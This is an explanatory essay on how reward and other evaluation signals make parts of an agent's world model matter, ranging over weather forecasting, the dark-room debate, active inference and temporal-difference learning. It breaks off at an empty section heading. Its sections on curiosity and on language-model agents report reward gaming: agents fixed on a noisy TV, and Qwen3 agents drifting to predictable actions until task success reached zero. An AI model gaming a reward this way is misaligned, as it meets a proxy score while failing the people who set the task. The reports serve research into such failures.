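# How an Evaluation Signal Gives an Agent's World Model Its Relevance

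## What it takes for part of a world model to matter

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, including the results of the agent's own actions. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms survive by holding "working models" of the world in their minds, on which they can try out an action before taking it. Engineers now build world models for robots, game-playing programs and video generators.

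The accuracy of a world model does not explain why some parts of it should matter more than others in what the agent does. A common explanation is that something outside the model scores how things are going. This score, called an *evaluation signal*, may be a reward in a game, a bodily need or a rating from a person. It can make some parts of the model important, and these can make other parts important in turn. People disagree about whether the signal also determines what the model's contents are about.

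*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus among researchers on what a world model is or what it should predict. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines a world model as predicting the next state of the environment from the current state and an action, while an agent selects actions given an objective. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of work on robots, says the model predicts the "task-relevant" aspects of the environment, but a task already reflects someone's view of what matters. The narrower definition in *Agentic World Modeling* keeps prediction separate from purpose, which makes it easier to see what each contributes.

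### Rain and cloud texture

Suppose a weather model forecasts two things for every square of a map: how much rain will fall, and the texture of the cloud, meaning how lumpy or smooth it will look from above. Suppose also that it forecasts both equally well. Training adjusts the model to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures its errors. For one square the loss might be

$$L = w_{\text{rain}}\left(\frac{\hat r - r}{\sigma_{\text{rain}}}\right)^2 + w_{\text{cloud}}\left(\frac{\hat c - c}{\sigma_{\text{cloud}}}\right)^2$$

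Here $\hat r$ and $\hat c$ are the forecasts, $r$ and $c$ are what happened, each $\sigma$ is the normal variation of its quantity, and each $w$ is a weight. If the two weights are equal, swapping "rain" and "cloud" throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing in the loss makes rain more important than cloud.

If the weights differ, one variable does count for more in training. Real weather models have unequal weights, but developers may choose them to balance the variables. *GraphCast* (2022) describes a global forecasting model, and *GraphCast-Mamba* (2026) lists its weights as 1 for temperature two metres above the ground and 0.1 for rainfall. The developers tuned the surface weights to get roughly comparable performance across all the variables, so the weights don't show that they thought rain a tenth as important as temperature. *AICON* (2026) describes a model in operational use,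 with weights from 0.1 for wind to 15 for pressure. Its developers chose them so that every variable would contribute a similar amount to the loss.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a model, AIFS, that forecasts both rain and cloud cover. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) gives total rainfall a weight of 0.025 and total cloud cover 0.1, but the figures are not directly comparable because the developers normalised the variables differently. The developers considered usefulness earlier, when they chose which variables to add. They knew what forecasts are used for, and "utility to users" guided them to add sunlight at the surface and wind at 100 metres for the renewable energy sector, and soil moisture for drought forecasting.

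The model can learn the weights during training. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Hierarchical Graph Neural Networks* (2024) does this for a regional dataset whose many variables made weights hard to choose by hand. In the usual version of the method, the model also estimates its uncertainty about each variable. The loss divides the squared error by the square of that uncertainty and adds a penalty for high uncertainty estimates. A variable therefore gets a large weight when it is easy to predict, whether or not anyone needs to know it.

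No real model has room for everything, so prediction does favour some contents over others, but it ranks them by the size of the errors that leaving them out would cause. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a model that predicts images. If its capacity is limited, it may use that capacity on the background, which fills most of the picture, and neglect a small moving object on which the agent's success depends. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which a model's skill at predicting the next step did not always go together with success at the task. A model that is accurate nearly everywhere can still be wrong in the few places the task depends on, and large errors elsewhere need not make a model unfit for the task.

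### The farmer's harvest

A farmer with wheat standing in the field can use the forecast to decide whether to cut today. Cutting now costs her 1,000 euros because she will have to dry the damp grain. Waiting costs nothing if the weather holds and 5,000 euros if it rains. To decide, she uses the forecast probability of rain, $p$, but not cloud texture. Her expected loss from waiting is $5{,}000p$ euros, so she should cut whenever $p$ is above 0.2.

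We can use the same figures to calculate what the forecast is worth. Suppose it rains on three such days in ten. Without a forecast, the farmer does best to cut every time, at a cost of 1,000 euros, since waiting would cost her 1,500 on average. With a perfect forecast of rain, she cuts only when rain is coming and her average cost falls to 300, so the forecast is worth 700 euros each time she faces the choice. A perfect forecast of cloud texture would be worth nothing to her if texture doesn't help predict rain.

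Meteorologists have long made this distinction. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated a forecast's *quality*, how well it matches what is later observed, from its *value*, the benefit people gain by using it in their decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote him as saying that "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." Quality can rise without changing value. If a better model raises the forecast chance of rain from 50% to 60% on a day when it does rain, the forecast has improved, but it is no more valuable to a farmer who cuts her wheat either way. Real decisions are more complicated than this one. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, thought the interaction of quality and value was too complex for theory to say much about, and wanted forecasters to work with users to measure value directly.

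For the operator of a solar plant using the same forecast, the order of importance reverses. Cloud matters a great deal and rain hardly at all, though no number inside the weather model has changed. The farmer may also come to care about cloud texture if lumpy cloud in the morning tends to mean rain by the afternoon. Texture then matters because it helps predict rain, which matters because it affects the harvest.

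### Represented, relevant, about something

Three questions are easy to run together here, and one can ask them of any agent with a world model.

One question is whether the model represents the thing at all. Before the 2025 update, AIFS had no variable for soil moisture, so its forecasts left it out, however much a farmer in a drought wanted it. The question is harder to answer for a *latent variable*, which a model infers rather than observes directly. A model might infer how wet the deeper soil is from weeks of rain and heat, and store the result in an internal state that nobody has labelled.

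The *relevance* of a representation is how much it affects what the agent chooses. We can test it by changing the representation and seeing whether the choice changes. If a farmer's estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow rises from 10% to 40%, she goes out to cut her wheat today, but changing the texture of the clouds in her world model doesn't affect her decision. Relevance comes in degrees and depends on the agent and the situation. Once the wheat is in the barn, even an accurate forecast of tomorrow's rain has little relevance to the harvest decision.

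*Reference* is what the representation is about. The engineers labeled one of the model's outputs "rain", but the label doesn't settle what the output represents. Moldovan and colleagues report that the previous version of AIFS frequently predicted negative rainfall, which is impossible. Forecasters commonly clip such numbers to zero, and the new version does this inside the model. A developer might also train a model on rain gauges that stood too near some garden sprinklers. Its output could then stand for rain or for water in gauges. The farmer acts on it in either case, so it is relevant even though its reference remains open. Accuracy doesn't settle the question, because a model that predicts the gauges perfectly will include the water from the sprinklers.

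### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The best-known statement of the difficulty about reference is the *symbol grounding problem*. Harnad (1990) considered systems that manipulate symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret these symbols as standing for things, as they do with the words in a book. Harnad asked how the interpretation could belong to the system itself rather than depend on its readers. Grounding a symbol means connecting it to something other than more symbols.

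Harnad's example is a person who has to learn Chinese with nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each character she looks up is defined only by other characters, so looking them up never gets her to what any of them means. The task is very hard if Chinese is to be her second language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it because they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks she could not learn Chinese this way as a first language, and he adds that the whole of Chinese literature would help her no more than the dictionary.

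The remedy he sketches starts from the senses. A learner forms internal copies of what reaches the eye, which let her tell one shape from another. She then learns to pick out the features that separate horses from everything she might confuse with a horse, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has them. She learns to connect "stripes" to what she sees in the same way. After that, she can learn some new words through words she already knows. If she were told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she could recognise her first zebra on sight, because "zebra" inherits its grounding from the two words that define it.

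None of this makes zebras matter to her, since she can pick one out of a herd of horses and have no reason to do anything about it. Symbols can also matter to someone who doesn't know what they mean. If someone who knows no Chinese earns a coin for every page of characters she arranges correctly by a rulebook, her behaviour will depend closely on the characters, but she still won't know which of them means "horse". Grounding and relevance can therefore each occur without the other, and Harnad's problem is about grounding.

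Harnad's account bears on relevance in two ways. First, his learner acquires categories from feedback. This is at least related to evaluation, though the feedback gives the correct name, which is more information than a score. Second, he discusses the *frame problem*, the difficulty of specifying in advance what changes and what stays the same. His example is a program that describes a scene sensibly but turns out to lack the fact that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He thinks such blunders are symptoms of ungrounded symbols. If he is right, some systems miss what is relevant to a situation because their symbols aren't connected to the things they refer to. But grounding the symbols would not give a system the farmer's preference for dry wheat.

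Harnad limits his claim to models of the mind. A machine such as a weather model can do its job without its symbols meaning anything to it. Some philosophers would still give evaluation a role here, because on *teleosemantic* theories, what a representation is about depends on what evolution or training selected it to do.

### Reward, value and the edge of the model

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning. A *reward* is an evaluation signal consisting of a single number at each step. For the farmer, it might be each day's income minus costs. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "cut when the chance of rain is above 20%". The *value* of a state is the total future reward the agent expects from it. Sowing day brings only expenses, but it can have a high value because a harvest tends to follow.

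Later rewards usually count for less. This is *discounting*, and the standard way to do it multiplies each reward by a further factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 8.1 if it arrives on the third step and about 1.35 if it arrives on the twentieth. Delay also makes it hard to know what caused a reward. After a poor harvest, the farmer may blame the seed or the week she ignored the forecast. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier states, actions or concepts an evaluation should attach to.

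*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes this in a standard formal framework. An environment has hidden states, actions that the agent can take and observations that it receives. One rule governs how states change, and another governs how they produce observations. The reward and the discount rate are specified separately. A world model in the narrow sense approximates the two rules. Reversing the sign of every reward, so that a ruined crop is rewarded and a good one penalized, makes the best policy the worst but leaves both rules unchanged. According to the article, a useful world model should also capture "which hidden variables matter for control". That is a reasonable engineering requirement, but those variables will differ between the farmer and someone who has bet on her crop failing.

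Many world models also predict the reward. For example, a model that forecasts rain and cloud might also forecast harvest income. The income forecast is one more prediction, and it becomes relevant when something uses it to choose actions.

An evaluation signal is external in that it arises outside the predictive model, though it can arise inside the body. For example, cells in the brainstem respond to carbon dioxide in the blood and help to drive the urge to breathe. They are only a few centimetres from the parts of the brain that do much of the predicting, but their signal is external because expecting plenty of air does not lower the carbon dioxide. A diver who understands exactly how the urge arises still feels it. Prediction error is harder to classify. It is also a score, but it measures the model's own forecasts against what the senses deliver, and one can imagine an agent with no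 other score to guide it.

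## The dark room: an agent that only tries to predict well

An agent scored only on its prediction error can improve its score by building a better model or by going where things are easier to predict. A farmer who cared only about being right about the weather could move to the Atacama Desert and forecast "dry" every day. An unlit, silent room would be even easier to predict, because nothing she saw or heard there would change. The *dark-room problem* is the question of why people and animals don't shut themselves in such a room if they act to avoid surprise.

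Critics raise it against the *free-energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, and against *predictive processing*, a family of theories on which the mind's core aim is to reduce prediction error. In these theories, *surprise* means how improbable an observation $o$ is under a model $m$:

$$\text{surprise} = -\ln p(o \mid m)$$

An observation has a surprise of about 0.1 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of 0.01. Organisms can't usually calculate surprise directly, so Friston proposes that they minimize *free energy*, a quantity that they can calculate and that is never smaller than the surprise. They do this by revising their beliefs and by acting.

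### Cave animals and camera robots

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present their disagreement as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, argues that if agents do not interpret what they sense, they would reduce surprise by going to the least stimulating place and staying there. If they can interpret it in any way at all, he says, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the free-energy principle seems true by definition.

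Friston answers that surprise exists only relative to a model. The entropy of the sensory input alone, $H(s)$, is low in a dark room for any agent, but an agent minimizes $H(s \mid m)$, its average surprise given what its model expects. An animal that expects light, movement and meals will find the room surprising and leave, while animals that have evolved to live in caves stay in the dark.

Unsatisfied, Thornton imagines four robots built to film football matches, all of which minimize surprise but calculate probabilities differently. Each robot's camera picks up a blob of pink pixels. The first robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. The second treats images made of blobs as normal and does nothing. The third expects texture, wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag. The fourth knows about football and the world, works out that there is an elephant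 on the pitch, and flees. The instruction to reduce surprise doesn't determine which of these a robot should do, or whether its model is about pixels, surfaces or elephants.

Friston responds that evolution, or a designer, will select the model with the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark objects that many species share a wood, each adapted in its own way, so someone has to specify the job and the timescale before one model can be called best. Friston says the job is to keep free energy low over time, and that some researchers equate evolutionary fitness with negative free energy. Even so, the animal leaves the dark room because of expectations that it didn't get by learning to predict the room. It has those expectations because ancestors with different ones died.

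### Hunger is predictable

Sun and Firestone (2020) reopened the argument in *The Dark Room Problem*. An agent that only tries to predict well would have no reason to leave the room when it got hungry, because hunger there is easy to predict. They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying with his eyes shut and correctly predicting that he will get hungrier and then die. An agent can represent its hunger accurately without the hunger having any relevance to what it does.

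Sun and Firestone then consider Friston's idea that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them. Suppose a thirsty agent predicts that it is drinking when it isn't. It can remove the error by finding water or by dropping the prediction, which may be easier. Perhaps the agent can't revise the prediction that it drinks when thirsty, but people who are fasting seem to revise it. Sun and Firestone compare Friston's idea with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that the term "reinforcing" explains nothing when stretched that far. Sun and Firestone worry that self-prediction is also either false or trivially true, since one could explain any action by saying that the agent predicted it.

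Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that organisms make optimistic predictions and hold some of them with high *precision*, meaning confidence. The body's expectation of adequate glucose persists through a famine, so the animal looks for food instead of getting used to starving. Precision can also shift, as when a hunger striker temporarily gives a social or political expectation more precision than the signals from her stomach. On this account, goals and beliefs differ only in how easily evidence changes them.

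In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone say that this covertly reintroduces desires, because which predictions count as optimistic depends on what the agent wants. They also describe someone who predicts that she will drink too much tonight and asks her friends to stop her. If predictions are self-fulfilling, hers should make her drink more. Confidence alone can't distinguish the predictions she tries to fulfil from those she tries to prevent, because she may be very confident in this one. Van de Cruys and his co-authors say that the model also contains expectations about when to act and when to update. Those could distinguish the two kinds of prediction, but they would then function as desires. In *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished note on the exchange, Klein (2020) describes the theory's toolkit as having "no desires, no drives, no reward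 signals".

### Expected free energy

Another reply came from Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that an agent minimizing free energy over the long run has to leave the room to learn about the world, even if its errors rise for a while. It chooses actions by their *expected free energy*. This is the central quantity in *active inference*, the part of Friston's theory that deals with action. *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024) gives the formula as an information-gain term and a preference term. Writing $\tilde p(o)$ for the distribution of observations the agent prefers, the expected free energy of a policy $\pi$ is

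$$G_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\,]\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}[\ln \tilde p(o)]$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state of the world and $q$ stands for the agent's forecasts. The first term measures how much the agent expects seeing $o$ to change its beliefs about $s$. The second term is larger when the agent expects to see things it likes less. The agent picks the policy with the lowest $G$.

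Suppose an agent in a dark room can stay or open the door. It thinks there is a 50% chance of food outside. If it stays, it will certainly see darkness and learn nothing. If it looks, it will see either food or bare ground and know which is there, an information gain of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The result depends on how it spreads its preferences over the three possible observations:

| Preferred observation | $G$ if it stays | $G$ if it looks | Choice |
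|---|---|---|---|
| None (1/3 each) | 1.10 | 0.41 | Look |
| Food (0.8, the others 0.1) | 2.30 | 0.57 | Look |
| Darkness (0.8, the others 0.1) | 0.22 | 1.61 | Stay |

In the first row, the agent leaves the room although it has no preference for anything outside, which answers the original objection. According to *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), reinforcement-learning researchers had often added information gain to an agent's objective as an extra term, justified only by the intuition that it would boost exploration. In active inference, information gain and preferences are part of the same formula, and the agent can trade one against the other. Something can therefore be relevant to an agent without any reward. For example, whether there is food outside affects what the agent does until it finds out.

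Once the agent has looked, though, it has nothing more to learn, and the first term falls to zero. If nothing outside changes, an agent with no preferences then scores staying and going the same, whether or not there was food. Sun and Firestone make a similar point about people, who reread favourite poems and, when terminally ill, take the trip they always meant to take, though neither does much to help them predict the future. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry reading in detail, but they don't think the free-energy principle has to, since they regard it as a framework for generating testable models.

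The preference term looks much like an evaluation signal. Between the second and third rows of the table, the agent's forecasts stay the same but its choice reverses, as it would if we reversed the sign of every reward. The mathematics also matches, because the term becomes expected reward if we define a reward $r(o) = \ln \tilde p(o)$. Conversely, we can turn any finite list of rewards into preferences by setting $\tilde p(o)$ proportional to $e^{r(o)}$. Normalizing these preferences adds the same constant to every policy's score in the example, so it changes no choice. *Scaling active inference* (2019) calls the term "extrinsic value" and describes it as fit with the agent's "prior beliefs (i.e., preferences)".

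A defender can say that these preferences are part of the agent's model, so nothing outside it does the scoring. But they can't be ordinary forecasts. If the agent learned them from experience, a long enough stay in the dark would teach it to prefer darkness, so at least some of them must resist change by new evidence. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) gives the example of an aversion to dehydration that natural selection has built in. Van de Cruys and his co-authors say that others can come from habit or from parents and peers. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that minimizing free energy is only a matter of fitting the facts unless the agent has preferences, in which case the minimum also reflects value. The preference term therefore functions as an evaluation signal, and the theory adds an account of how it combines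 with curiosity and where it might come from.

### Held by a noisy television

An engineer might try to keep an agent out of the dark room by rewarding it for prediction error, so that it looks for things it can't yet predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents this way in 54 simulated environments, without access to the game's score. One version collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the agent kept hitting bricks because the pattern of those remaining became more complicated. It also avoided losing, since that sent it back to a familiar start. The researchers suggest that curiosity does well partly because game designers are good at leading players through a task, so some of the agents' success may come from the designers' earlier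 choices about what was worth finding.

This reward is vulnerable to random noise. If an agent can turn on a television that shows only static, its predictions will always fail and it will always collect a reward. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this by giving an agent control of a television in a 3D maze, where it could reward itself without making real progress. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and its first remedy to earlier work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in 1991. The remedy is to reward errors only when they shrink over time.

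*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures the damage in a grid of 900 cells. The agent can learn to predict what it will see in 450 of them, while others show 200 new random binary digits on every visit. Even a perfect model would have an average error of about 7.07 on the random digits. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for raw prediction error still had an error of 7.11 on the learnable cells. An agent rewarded for visiting unfamiliar states had an error of 2.22 on the same cells.

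Information gain avoids the trap in principle. Each toss of a fair coin has a surprise of 0.69 nats, no matter how many tosses an agent has seen, but an agent that knows the coin is fair learns nothing about it from another toss. However, the agent has to tell noise from a pattern it hasn't worked out yet, which is difficult.

### Two experiments with language-model agents

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, reports something close to a dark room in practice. Wang trained three sizes of the language model Qwen3 on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent earned 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing. At each step it also predicted a few features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program checked the predictions. The agent gained points when its prediction score rose and lost points when it fell, but this could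 change its total for a whole attempt by at most 0.1.

Success rose at first, then fell to zero for all three model sizes, while prediction accuracy approached 100%. The agents drifted towards familiar situations and predictable actions until they ran out of steps. The middle-sized model, which succeeded about half the time without the bonus, reached zero success after 85 training steps.

Such a small bonus could do this because of the training method, GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It first divides each score's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail, with bonuses of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. After the division, their scores are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Making every bonus ten times smaller wouldn't change these scores. Whenever the whole group fails,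 the agent learns only from the prediction bonus. When Wang removed the division, the bonus no longer did harm, but it didn't help either. The middle-sized model succeeded 51.6% of the time, against 52.6% for a control with no prediction bonus.

In a separate puzzle with hidden rules, the smallest model learned to predict the rewarded features with 99% accuracy in about 20 steps, but did no better at the task than random actions. Its score on a test of its beliefs about the puzzle's hidden state fell from 0.51 to 0.24. The reward had made some contents of its world model important at the expense of those the task needed. Wang ran each condition only once and tested on 32 games at a time, so small differences between conditions mean little, though chance is unlikely to explain a fall from about 50% to zero.

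*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) found that rewarding a model for accurate predictions also improved its success at tasks. The researchers recorded a model's attempts at tasks, then gave it a history and an action from those recordings and asked it to predict what came next. It received a reward of 1 if its answer was close enough in meaning to the real outcome and 0 otherwise. They left out most of the examples that were easy to predict. With no reward for completing tasks, the success rate of a Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld rose from 13.0% to 32.6%. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a Qwen3 model went from 31.9% to 38.8%. Further training with task rewards raised the ALFWorld figure to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for task rewards alone. These are averages over three runs. A control that rewarded only the correct format reached 15.1% on ALFWorld,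 so most of the gain from prediction training there came from learning to predict.

Both results can be true because the agents could raise their prediction scores in different ways. Wang's agents chose the actions whose results they had to predict, so they could score better by choosing actions with more predictable results. In the other study, the history and the action were already recorded, so the model could score better only by predicting better. That study also used GRPO and the same division, but there the division magnified differences in how well the model predicted one fixed outcome. Wang's alternative explanation is that a reward is safer if the differences within a group disappear once the agent has mastered the task, as they would with a score of 0 or 1. Neither study tested the other's set-up, so how much each difference matters is unknown.

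Recorded data can still contain too many easy examples. When the researchers kept all of them, success on ALFWorld fell to 2.9%. They traced this to invalid actions, which made up 43.2% of the model's attempts and came to dominate the training reward. When they used scripted attempts without invalid actions, keeping the easy examples no longer caused a large drop.

The successful agent did not get its goals from prediction either. It started from a model that developers had already trained to follow instructions, and it had collected its data while attempting tasks that people had set. After the prediction training, it predicted that a knife was most likely to be on the countertop, and it went there because the task required one.

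## A corridor with one reward: how value spreads back through a model

If an agent needs a knife, a countertop matters only because the knife is on it. Much of what matters to any agent matters indirectly, because rewards are rare and most actions only lead up to them. A simple example is a corridor of five states, $s_1$ to $s_5$. An agent starts in $s_1$ and always moves one step to the right. It receives a reward of 1 on entering $s_5$, where the episode ends, and no reward anywhere else. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.9.

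The value of $s_4$ is 1, since the reward comes on the next step. Each state further back is worth 0.9 times the one after it, so $s_3$ is worth 0.9, $s_2$ 0.81 and $s_1$ 0.729. *Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar five-state world to show what the discount does. Only the state next to the goal would have any value if $\gamma$ were 0. If it were 1, every state would be worth the same, and an agent that could turn round would have no reason to take the shorter route. The agent in this corridor can't turn round, so its values don't affect its behaviour yet. They would if it could choose between starting in $s_1$ and $s_3$.

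### One state further back each time

At first the agent knows none of these values. In *temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, it corrects its estimate $V(s)$ after every step, using the reward $r$ it has just received and its estimate for the next state, $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The learning rate $\eta$, here 0.5, sets how far the estimate moves. The part in brackets is the *TD error*, the gap between what the agent expects now and what it expected a step ago.

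Suppose every estimate starts at 0. On the first three moves of the first episode, there is no reward and the next state's estimate is 0, so the error is 0 and nothing changes. On the fourth move, the error is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 1$, and the estimate for $s_4$ rises to 0.5. In the second episode, $s_3$ leads to a state with an estimate of 0.5, so its error is 0.45 and its estimate rises to 0.225. The estimate for $s_4$ moves half the remaining distance to 1, reaching 0.75.

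| After episode | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Correct value | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The agent never receives a reward when it leaves $s_3$. That state gains value only because $s_4$ already has some, and $s_2$ then gains value from $s_3$ in the same way. The state at the start of the corridor gains no value until the fourth episode, and its value takes 17 episodes to come within 1% of the correct figure.

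Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) gives the example of a weatherman who forecasts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If he says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday. A method that compares forecasts with outcomes has to wait until Saturday, then raises or lowers the forecast depending on whether it rains.

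Learning from a guess can work better than waiting for the real outcome. Sutton gives the example of a board game in which a player reaches a position she has never seen. It leads to one that she knows loses 90% of the time, but she wins anyway. If she learned from the outcome, she would mark the new position as a winner. TD learning marks it as a poor one, which is probably right, because the win came from luck later in the game. But TD learning can also go wrong. If the bad position always led to a win when the player reached it through the new one, learning from outcomes could pick this up, but TD learning would pass back the bad position's poor average.

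The update does not require $r$ to be a reward. Sutton points out that a player could use the same method to predict how many pieces will be left at the end of the game. The spreading is a way of predicting the future, and the evaluation signal determines which prediction counts as value.

### Finishing the job without another step

After one walk down the corridor, the agent has seen everything there is to see, yet the TD learner needs three more walks before the reward has any effect on $s_1$. An agent that keeps a model can do the rest by calculation. Its model records that each state leads to the next and that entering $s_5$ pays 1. Starting from the far end, it works out

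$$\begin{aligned}
V(s_4) &= 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1\\
V(s_3) &= 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9\\
V(s_2) &= 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81\\
V(s_1) &= 0 + 0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729
\end{aligned}$$

One backward sweep gives every value exactly. Every move in the agent's model has a single certain result, so the agent can set each value outright instead of moving it only halfway. If the sweep began at $s_1$, it would use each neighbour's old value, and the agent would need four sweeps. Sutton notes that a learner can also work backwards through a sequence it remembers, but it then has to store the whole sequence and wait for it to end.

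The right order for updating states is obvious in a corridor, but in a world with thousands of states and many routes between them, the agent has to decide which ones to update in the time it has. It can pick them at random, as in Dyna, a method Sutton proposed in 1990. As *Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the agent takes a real step, updates its values and records the result in its model. It then updates some randomly chosen earlier situations too, using the model's predictions in place of new experience.

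Suppose a Dyna agent has finished its first episode, so $s_4$ has a value of 0.5 and the other states have a value of 0. Picking $s_1$ or $s_2$ now changes no values. For the reward to affect $s_1$'s value, the agent has to pick $s_3$, later $s_2$, and then later $s_1$, which takes 12 random picks on average.

Moore and Atkeson, in *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the random picks with a queue and called the method *prioritized sweeping*. Whenever a state's value changes, the agent looks up the states that lead to it and adds each one to the queue, with a priority equal to the size of the change multiplied by the probability of the transition. The agent always updates the state at the head of the queue. In the corridor, the reward changes the value of $s_4$, which adds $s_3$ to the queue, then $s_2$, then $s_1$, and the queue is empty after four updates. On a second walk, the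 outcomes match the agent's predictions, so it has hardly any updating to do.

The queue saved much experience in large mazes. Moore and Atkeson counted the steps an agent took before 98% of its later decisions were the best ones. Each method could process ten states per real step. In a maze of 4,528 states, prioritized sweeping took 59,000 steps, while a version of Dyna with optimistic estimates for unexplored places took 245,000. The gap narrowed to 200,000 against 310,000 when half of the agent's moves went astray at random. In a maze of only 117 states, prioritized sweeping was slower, taking 1,200 steps against Dyna's 900.

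They also compared prioritized sweeping with re-solving the whole model after every observation, using ten random systems of 500 states where the task was only to predict how each run would end. After 300 seconds on early-1990s computers, the average error was 0.23 for the full solution, 0.079 for TD learning and 0.021 for prioritized sweeping. The full solution made good use of each observation but was so slow that it processed very few.

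### Storing visits apart from reward

A value combines where the agent will go with what it will get there, and a TD learner can't change one without the other when the reward changes. Suppose it has learned all four values correctly, and someone then moves the reward so that entering $s_3$ gives a reward of 1 and entering $s_5$ gives none. The agent still walks to the end. On its next trip, the error at $s_2$ is $1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 1$, and the value of $s_2$ rises to 1.31, when it should be 1. The estimate includes both the new reward and the old one, which no longer exists. The value of $s_1$ should change too, but it stays the same on this trip.

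Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a way to keep the two apart, the *successor representation*. For every pair of states it stores $M(s, \tilde s)$, the number of times the agent can expect to enter $\tilde s$ in future if it is now in $s$, with later visits discounted:

$$M(s,\tilde s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(s_{t+1}=\tilde s)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right], \qquad V(s)=\sum_{\tilde s}M(s,\tilde s)\,R(\tilde s)$$

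Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the agent enters $\tilde s$ and 0 otherwise, and $R(\tilde s)$ is the reward for entering it. For the corridor, $M$ is

| From | Enter $s_2$ | Enter $s_3$ | Enter $s_4$ | Enter $s_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| $s_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| $s_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| $s_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the reward moves from $s_5$ to $s_3$, the values change from the last column to the column for $s_3$, so $s_2$ becomes 1, $s_1$ becomes 0.9, and $s_3$ and $s_4$ become 0 because the agent has already gone past the reward. The agent needs only the new list of rewards to update these values, without planning or making further trips. Experimenters have run a similar test on rats by changing what a food is worth to the animal and watching whether its behaviour changes at once.

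The agent can learn $M$ with the TD update by treating each arrival at $\tilde s$ as if it were the reward. It can do this even in a corridor with no reward. After one walk with a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for each state's immediate successor is already 0.5. The finished table describes the corridor but doesn't make any place more important than another, which is the role of $R$. Moving the reward doesn't change what each state refers to, since $s_3$ stands for the same place whether or not the reward is there. In this example, the designer set these references by labelling the states, without using the reward.

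However, $M$ holds for only one way of behaving. The new value of 0 for $s_3$ is correct for an agent that always moves right, but an agent that could step back to $s_2$ and return would collect the reward again. Successor features extend the idea from states to features of states. Lehnert and Littman (2019) point out in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work on these features assumed that the transitions never change. If someone bricks up the corridor between $s_3$ and $s_4$, six of the ten non-zero entries in $M$ become wrong, while an agent with a step-by-step model has one entry to correct before it sweeps again.

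### A lamp that changes nothing

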